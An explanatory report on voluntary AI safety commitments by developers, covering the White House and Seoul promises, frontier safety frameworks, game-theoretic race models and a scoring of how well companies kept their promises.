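# Self-regulation by AI developers: its limits and the comparison with carbon emitters

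## What is AI self-regulation, and what have developers promised?

AI self-regulation means that the companies that develop artificial intelligence write their own safety rules, apply them, and judge whether they have kept them, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Most of these rules are voluntary commitments, which are public promises to do things no law requires. Since 2016, the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have made such promises to one another, to the US government, at an international summit, and in their own policy documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observe that much of AI policy worldwide centres on voluntary action of this kind.

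### From promises to law

Self-regulation, co-regulation and statutory regulation differ in who is responsible for the rules. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines them in its statement of principles, *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008). Under self-regulation, industry runs a scheme without formal oversight, and usually without a legal backstop to guarantee enforcement. Ofcom's example is the Internet Watch Foundation, which handles the reporting and removal of abusive images of children. Under co-regulation, industry and a public authority run the scheme together, and the authority usually keeps the power to step in. The Dutch system for classifying films and television works this way. Under statutory regulation, a legislature or regulator defines the rules and public authorities enforce them.

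AI policy has relied heavily on government-brokered promises, which Ofcom's scale does not list separately. Officials bring companies together, agree a text with them and announce it, but take no power to enforce it. This is still self-regulation by Ofcom's definition.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company or its industry | Nobody with legal power | A developer's own safety policy |
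| Government-brokered promise | Companies and officials agree a text | Usually the companies | Nobody with legal power | White House commitments, 2023 |
| Co-regulation | Industry, often with official approval | Industry and a public authority | The authority, as a backstop | Dutch film and television ratings |
| Law with penalties | Legislature or regulator | Public authority | Public authority and courts | The European Union's AI Act |

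In practice, these categories overlap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires certain developers to implement safety frameworks and report safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The developer still writes the framework, so the law involves a good deal of co-regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable models.

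Breaking a voluntary promise may still bring a legal penalty in the US. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has treated companies' failure to keep certain public promises as deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, warned that AI promises could expose the signatories in the same way. The offence would be misleading the public, so a developer that had promised nothing would not run this risk, and a vague promise would carry less risk than a precise one.

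### The promises, 2016 to 2024

The Partnership on AI was an early joint effort that required little of its members. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced it on 28 September 2016 as a non-profit organisation that would study AI and recommend good practice. Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, presented it as a forum for open discussion. According to the founders' press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), corporate and non-corporate members would be equally represented on the board, and the body did not intend to lobby governments.

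Members of the Partnership on AI "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in its *Tenets*, which include protecting privacy, making AI systems understandable to people, and opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights. The tenets do not appoint anyone to check members' conduct or set any consequence for falling short. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in 2020 after about a year, and wrote that it had not found any change in the member companies' attitude. One member's disappointment is weak evidence about the Partnership's influence, but the tenets gave Access Now no procedure for complaint.

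The White House commitments of July 2023 were much more specific. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises:

1. Test models by attacking them deliberately ("red-teaming"), with outside experts among the attackers, for dangers that range from biological weapons and hacking to bias.
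2. Share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
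8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A scope clause limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company behind its rivals could therefore release a new model that those promises didn't cover. When eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), the White House changed the clause for that round to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

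Wang and colleagues found that the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the signatories or to tell the public what they had done. To score the companies, the researchers had to rely on what each one chose to publish.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea; and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025 the UK government (2024) had added more organisations to the list.

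Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and say what it would do if a model reached them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also contains the strongest promise of the series, which is that, in the extreme, a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

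The provisions on checking are far weaker. Companies define their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may keep commercially sensitive details from the public. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a signatory could comply by saying that none do.

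The US government has since continued to rely on voluntary agreements. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to let it review frontier models under a voluntary framework that the administration does not plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that a White House accord that six companies signed in September also created no new regulatory requirements.

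### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at given levels of danger. Anthropic (2023) published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September of that year and gave the Seoul signatories an example to follow. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

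A developer worried about biological weapons might write down a capability threshold before its next model is ready. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines this as an ability that is relevant to a particular threat and may pose unacceptable risk unless the developer addresses it. Here the threshold might be that the model gives an amateur substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Staff then test the model, perhaps with questions about laboratory steps that beginners usually get wrong. If it does badly, the company can release it with its ordinary protections and test again later. If it crosses the threshold, the company's framework requires stronger safeguards.

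Anthropic calls those stronger safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and described its plans for them in October 2024. Some limit what people can do with the model. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, scan requests and answers in real time so that the system can block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring looks for misuse the classifiers missed, and users with a legitimate need, such as safety testers, can apply for adjusted settings. Other safeguards protect against theft, for example by requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights.

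Anthropic's original policy contained a pause commitment, a promise that if the safeguards were not ready when the test result came in, the company would stop training or releasing models until they were. The UK government's 2023 good-practice document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, described the same sequence, in which developers set thresholds in advance, tie safeguards to each, and are prepared to pause. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

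Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a matter of judgement, because somebody has to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, and say what counts as crossing. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The company that makes this judgement also bears the cost of the safeguards if the answer is yes. Outsiders also have little to hold the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, found the commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

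### The layers between developer and user

Frameworks govern what happens inside a developer, but most people never deal with a developer directly. Suppose a shopper opens the chat window on a furniture retailer's website to ask about a refund. The answer depends on several layers, together called the technology stack. At the bottom are chips from a company such as Nvidia, in data centres run by a cloud provider such as Amazon. A developer such as OpenAI has trained the model on that hardware. The retailer is the deployer, the business that builds the model into a product. It supplies the returns policy and decides what the assistant may offer. The shopper is the user. One company can occupy several layers, as Google does when it designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells finished products.

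The White House commitments fitted this structure poorly. The July 2023 text does not distinguish between layers. When a chip maker and several business software companies signed in September, the new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), added a sentence recognising that actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles, without specifying which responsibilities belong to which role. Wang and colleagues note the odd result that companies that mostly do not develop models promised to guard model weights, and recommend that future commitments name the layer to which each promise applies.

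If the assistant tells a shopper about a refund that the retailer never offered, the cause may be the model, the retailer's instructions, or both, and the shopper cannot see either.

### Why governments and companies chose promises

The case for voluntary commitments was reasonable in 2023 and rested in large part on speed. The signatories undertook them immediately, while legislation would have had to pass Congress. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a "bridge to government action", and the July text called them only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Since the commitments were meant to be temporary and no law on frontier models was ready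 to replace them, the fair comparison was with having no rules in the meantime.

Officials also lacked the knowledge to write detailed rules. Developers had the unreleased models, the staff who knew how to test them and the records of what had gone wrong. Even they had no settled methods for safety testing, which the July commitments describe as an open area of scientific inquiry. A legislator who wanted to set a threshold for biological risk in 2023 would have had to specify a test that nobody had yet agreed on. Ofcom had argued fifteen years earlier that industry-led schemes in communications markets can act quickly, draw on industry expertise and often cost society less than formal regulation, though some cost more to run than a regulator doing the same job.

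Companies can easily revise their promises as knowledge improves. Anthropic put eight versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, a pace that few legislatures could match. Promises can also apply across borders. The Seoul list includes companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China, and no single parliament governs them all. Wang and colleagues criticise how the White House commitments turned out, but they grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. According to Williams and Freund, the developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

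Developers that are free to revise their promises can also weaken them. Critics argue that voluntary promises fail when safety costs money, because a developer that delays a model loses customers and investment to rivals that do not, and no authority can make it wait. Ofcom's guidance lends this argument some support, since Ofcom considers self-regulation unlikely to suit an industry whose members have incentives to stay out of a scheme or break its code.

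Critics also argue that developers pass responsibility for harm to the businesses that deploy their models and the people who use them. A developer that publishes a list of inappropriate uses, as the White House signatories promised to do, gives its customers useful information, but it can also cite the list in its own defence when a customer misuses the model. The critics compare this with how carbon emitters encouraged consumers to see climate change as a matter of their own household choices.

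## Why might a company break a safety promise when safety costs money?

A company that keeps a safety promise bears the whole cost, while other people get much of the benefit. If its rivals break their own promises, it may also lose customers to them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument about AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. Economists had long made similar arguments about other industries, including polluting ones.

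### Who pays for safety, and who benefits

Many harms from AI are externalities, meaning that they fall on people other than those who profit from the activity. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered the people who had bought the cars and also pedestrians, who weren't customers and so couldn't respond by refusing to buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that produces intimate images of someone without their consent, which harms the victim but not the company that made the system. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that some harms from the most capable models could exceed anything a developer could pay in compensation. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so on a purely financial view it has no more reason to prevent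 a $100 billion disaster than a $10 billion one.

A company bears the cost of safeguards immediately. It pays for staff, data and testing, and it may have to sell a slower product or give up a lucrative one, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. Delay can cost more than any of these. The first company to sell a new kind of system can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips and researchers before its competitors do.

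Askell and colleagues concede that being first is not always an advantage. Latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and learn from how the market responds. If these benefits outweigh the advantages of being first in AI, companies have much less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues deliberately analyze the more pessimistic case, in which being first is better.

Suppose being first matters, and one developer cuts its testing to release sooner. Its rivals fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut their own testing. If they all do, they end up in roughly the positions they started from, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, because each developer can gain by abandoning restraint even though all would be better off if everyone kept to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on the judgements of 272 experts, describes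 AI safety in these terms and concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

A company is more likely to break a safety promise if nobody will notice. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model by using it for a week, and the developer may not know how the model will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, and no standardised outside audits. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), developers also do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum.

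Drug companies also benefit from speed, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. So competition need not reduce safety, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out, but it does when companies avoid paying for the harm they cause. The case for expecting this in AI rests mostly on theory and evidence from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

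### A worked example

In this example, two developers have each promised to use a costly safeguard, and each must now decide whether to keep or drop it. The table gives illustrative profits for each developer in arbitrary units.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the safeguard | Company 10, rival 10 | Company 4, rival 14 |
| Company drops the safeguard | Company 14, rival 4 | Company 7, rival 7 |

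If the rival keeps the safeguard, the company earns 10 by keeping it and 14 by dropping it. If the rival drops it, the company earns 4 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. The company earns more by dropping the safeguard in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn 7, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Their promises don't change this because there is no penalty for breaking them.

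Suppose that a company that breaks its promise faces a sanction of size S, and that the breach is detected with probability p. The average penalty for breaking the promise is then pS. If the rival keeps the safeguard, dropping it yields 14 − pS, which is less than the 10 from keeping it once pS exceeds 4. If the rival drops the safeguard, dropping it too yields 7 − pS, which is less than the 4 from keeping it once pS exceeds 3. When pS is above 4, keeping the promise is the better choice whatever the rival does. When pS is between 3 and 4, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one of them would still cheat.

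The sanction needed, S, depends heavily on the chance of detection, p. If p is 0.2, S must exceed 20, which is more than the 14 a company earns by cheating successfully and may be more than it can pay. If p is 0.8, a sanction of just over 5 is enough. Better verification can therefore replace a much larger penalty, and a severe penalty does little if nobody can detect the breach.

### When promises come with sanctions

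*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a more detailed model in which developers can also decline to promise anything. The model extends the race in an earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers work through about 100 rounds towards a prize of 10,000 units. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions at a cost of 1 unit, or skip them and, in the main examples, move 50 per cent faster. The two also share 4 units of income per round in proportion to their speed, but the prize matters far more. A developer that skips precautions throughout risks a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

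The outcome depends on how likely that disaster is. With the 50 per cent speed advantage, there are three ranges:

- Below about 33 per cent, two developers that skip precautions earn more on average than two that take them, because they progress faster and usually survive.
- Between about 33 and 78 per cent, both would earn more if both were careful, but carelessness still spreads. This is the collective action problem.
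- Above about 78 per cent, the danger to a developer's own prize is enough to make careful behaviour prevail.

Before the race, the developers can agree to take precautions in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Takes precautions if the other side also commits, otherwise skips them; never punishes |
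| AS-out | No | Always takes precautions |
| AU-in | Yes | Promises precautions, then skips them |
| AU-out | No | Skips precautions openly |
| PS | Yes | Behaves like AS-in, but punishes a partner that cheats |

Punishment slows the cheating developer down. In the first version of the model, another developer imposes the punishment and loses some speed too. The second version has an outside institution, such as the European Union, impose it, which removes the PS strategy. The researchers then imagine a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, and calculate which strategies prevail in the long run.

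The researchers first considered penalties for all risk-taking, whether or not the developer had promised anything. When punishment slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppressed risk-taking across much of the lowest range, where developers were better off taking risks. The researchers call this over-regulation. Risk-taking remained common in much of the middle range, where precautions were needed, when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target.

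Voluntary commitments backed by sanctions did better on both counts. At low risk, AU-out prevailed because developers that had promised nothing faced no penalty. PS prevailed in the lower part of the middle range, and AS-out prevailed at higher risks. Developers gained little by refusing to commit, because PS players took precautions only with partners who had also committed, which left those who refused with no careful rival to overtake. When punishment was inefficient, some AU-in developers, which committed and then cheated, survived. Institutional sanctions gave similar results, although a weaker penalty reduced carelessness less in the middle range.

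These results favour promises backed by penalties, which few AI commitments made since 2016 have had. They make a weaker case against regulating everyone. The model judges whether a low-risk race is beneficial by the developers' own earnings, and it classes disaster risks of up to one in three as low. If the disaster also harmed outsiders, the range in which risk-taking benefits everyone would shrink. The model also assumes that whoever imposes the sanction can see the breach, though detecting it is often the hardest part in practice.

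### Would the fear of a shared disaster be enough?

Some AI disasters would ruin the developers along with everyone else, which gives them a selfish reason for restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers whose earnings would all vanish in a catastrophe. Each weighs only its own losses and hopes to win the market by arriving first. When they race, they put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. When they follow a common rule that sets the best pace for the three together, the probability falls to 6 per cent.

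If only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. One company slowing down therefore achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model reproduced an assumed racing speed, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for separating the effect of the contest for the market from that of the externality. With an assumed risk of 75 per cent, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation.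 With an assumed risk of 25 per cent, the contest explains 44 per cent and the externality explains the larger part.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without government. In their model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and any AI model that gets ahead of it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, constant racing is not a stable outcome, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses to let the research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist.

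The two papers differ largely because each developer in Gan's model chooses one research level and sticks to it, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. The worked example changes in the same way if the companies face their choice every year. Suppose each keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A company that cheats gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Keeping the promise pays if the company values next year's profit at more than about 57 per cent of this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, a company that cheats gains 4 in each of those years, and the figure rises to about 76 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh similarly conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a time.

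People seem to respond to what their rivals do, at least in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where a safe move advanced them 1 step and an unsafe one advanced them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind, though the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These last two findings are exploratory and concern individuals playing for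 themselves, so they offer modest support for a claim about companies.

### Reputation, customers and lawsuits

A company that breaks a promise may lose its customers' trust. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests that, over the long run, this loss could outweigh the short-term pressure to release risky models. In another race model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a careless developer may get caught, and then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. In the worked example, customers would likewise have to find out about the broken promise before they could punish the company by withdrawing their trust.

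Customers also need a safer product to switch to. Suppose that a company loses 5 in reputation if it drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it, but nothing if both drop it. The 14 in the table becomes 9, and the 7 doesn't change. Each company now does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so they may both keep the safeguard or both drop it. Reputation can therefore sustain a good standard across an industry, but it may do little to restore one that has collapsed.

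Business customers have a more direct reason to pay for reliability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a developer that sells access to its model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay more for a safer model, so the developer can profit from safety even if nobody blames it for the mistake.

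In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for safety before it negotiates its fees, and its customers then keep part of the gain. Tsoy deals with everyday errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks. For everyday errors, the argument that competition encourages investment in safety is strong, but it doesn't extend to people the agency's chatbot never serves.

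Lawsuits can force a company to compensate outsiders it harms. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that claimants may struggle to trace an AI harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. A company's ability to pay also limits what a claimant can recover. Fear of lawsuits should therefore be best at deterring harms that are traceable and moderate in size.

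### Staff pressure and the "race to the top"

Companies are made up of people, many of whom do not want to harm anyone. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking to examine the worst case, but say they do not find this picture plausible. Staff are also better placed than customers or courts to notice breaches, because they work inside the company. A developer that needs scarce researchers has reason to listen to its staff. Yet Mark, in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that employees keep resigning because their companies invest too little in safety, which suggests that staff care a good deal about safety but do not always get their way.

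In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition for staff can raise standards throughout the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This matches the version of the example in which each company copies the other, with a respected company setting the pattern.

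There is some evidence for a race to the top. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Bau (2026), an AI researcher, points to Anthropic's costlier decision in April to hold back a new model at a time of fierce competition and fast-growing revenue, and concludes that the race to the top was working, "at least so far".

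Altman's statement shows that one company's promise can prompt another, but not that either company will keep its promise when the cost rises. The account of the recruits comes from the head of a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's position is more qualified than the slogan. The strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation.

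### Promises made to hold off regulation

Developers may also behave well to persuade legislators that new laws are unnecessary. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that fear of costly regulation can make safety profitable, though it warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. One developer's scandal could bring a strict law that penalises the whole industry. Each developer therefore wants the others to behave well, but can also rely on their good behaviour instead of behaving well itself.

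The threat of regulation also has to be credible. In the US, it weakened when Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had established federal AI safety requirements, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records. And if a company makes a promise to reassure legislators, the announcement may reassure them years before anyone can tell whether the company has kept the promise.

### Which promises should hold?

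If the argument is right, developers will keep promises that are cheap or profitable and weaken those that cost them sales. They should also be better at keeping promises that outsiders can check. This leads to fairly specific predictions about the kinds of promise that developers made at the White House and in Seoul.

| Promise | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders see a breach? | Prediction |
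|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Yes | Holds, though the content may be vague |
| Reward people who report flaws | Low, and it improves the product | Mostly | Holds |
| Protect model weights from theft | High, but it protects the company's own property | Rarely | Holds up to the level that suits the company |
| Test thoroughly before release | Rises when a rival is close to releasing | Partly | Weakens under pressure |
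| Withhold a model until safeguards are ready | Potentially very high | Only with access to the test results | Fails first |

A promise can also become more expensive after a company makes it. A pause commitment brings good publicity and costs almost nothing while no model is near the danger threshold. It becomes expensive when a valuable model crosses the threshold and a competitor is ready to release its own. If this argument is right, developers will abandon or rewrite such promises at about that point, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The argument would be weakened if developers repeatedly gave up large revenues to keep unenforceable promises while their rivals carried on.

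## Have developers done what they promised?

Companies' own publications show that, on average, they have done about half of what they promised the White House. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. Companies' records vary widely, and most of the evidence is what they chose to disclose.

### Scoring the White House commitments

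Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For instance, they split the promise to research risks to society into four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, and protect children? With 16 signatories, this made 480 items to score.

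A company earned a point if documents it had released by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of interpretation. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

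The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed more than 15 months before. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic means little because it amounts to one point, the value of a single indicator.

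The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The gap is wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies, who averaged 40.7 per cent. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average for the September group. Inflection is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than being the kind of company that joins the Forum. Membership could itself earn points for sharing information, but only on two indicators, which are worth less than 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and others.

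### Which promises scored well?

The averages for the eight commitments run from 92 per cent down to about 23 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% | Half the companies make no such models and got full marks |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 describe what their models can do; five report safety evaluations |
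| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | All 16 joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with government |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed in the promise |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
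| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 22.9% | Only Anthropic showed that it has a programme to detect insider threats |

The average score for watermarking overstates the industry's performance, because eight companies, including Anthropic, earned full marks for having no audio or image models to watermark. The eight that do make such models still averaged 83.9 per cent, higher than the average for any other promise, although Apple scored zero. Six of these eight help to steer the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets a standard for labelling where content came from. A shared standard may have made this promise easier to keep.

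Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights: 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks on all three indicators because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. No other company received this allowance, although the researchers note that some signatories largely do not develop models. The average is 22.9 per cent with Palantir's marks and 16.7 per cent without them. The researchers also write in the results section that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which is true only if Palantir scored zero. Palantir's extra points also raise the overall average by about 0.6 percentage points, which probably helps to explain why the abstract gives that average as 52 per cent.

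Weight security has the lowest score of any promise on either figure, but that is weak evidence that companies broke it. Describing their defences in detail might help a thief, so companies could have good reason to say little. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more without much danger.

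The low score for rewarding people who report flaws is more surprising, since companies should keep this promise if the argument about costs is right. They also have good reason to advertise these rewards, known as bug bounties, because people can't claim one they haven't heard of. Yet half the signatories showed no sign of having one that covered AI. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as proof of compliance, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Cost alone evidently does not explain which promises companies keep.

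Where bounties existed, they often excluded the most relevant flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that a programme could arguably comply while excluding many problems with models. He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks because they found that its programme did cover such problems, so either OpenAI had changed the programme or the assessors interpreted its terms differently.

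The scores for testing can understate or overstate what a company did. Salesforce ran 19 internal exercises in which staff attacked its models, but got no point because it did not show that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. OpenAI got full marks, based largely on its report on a model called o1. Earlier in 2024, according to Transformer, OpenAI had rushed a different model, GPT-4o, through internal testing in one week, and a whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator cannot record whether the testers had enough time.

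Companies could also score points for vague promises while doing things that undermined those promises. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step because the White House had not specified what would be enough, and they question whether promises this broad mean anything.

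### Missing and late safety reports

The promise to publish reports on new models is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can see what was published. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but fewer published the less flattering parts. By the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had reported both safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). In their company-by-company notes, Wang and colleagues identify specific gaps in the reports on flagship models.

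| Company and model | What was missing at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Nova | The results of the adversarial testing it said it had done |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 | The results of adversarial testing; effects on fairness and bias |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Safety results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; risks to society |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 | Safety results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
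| OpenAI, o1 | A comprehensive account of the model's limitations; the uses for which it is suitable |

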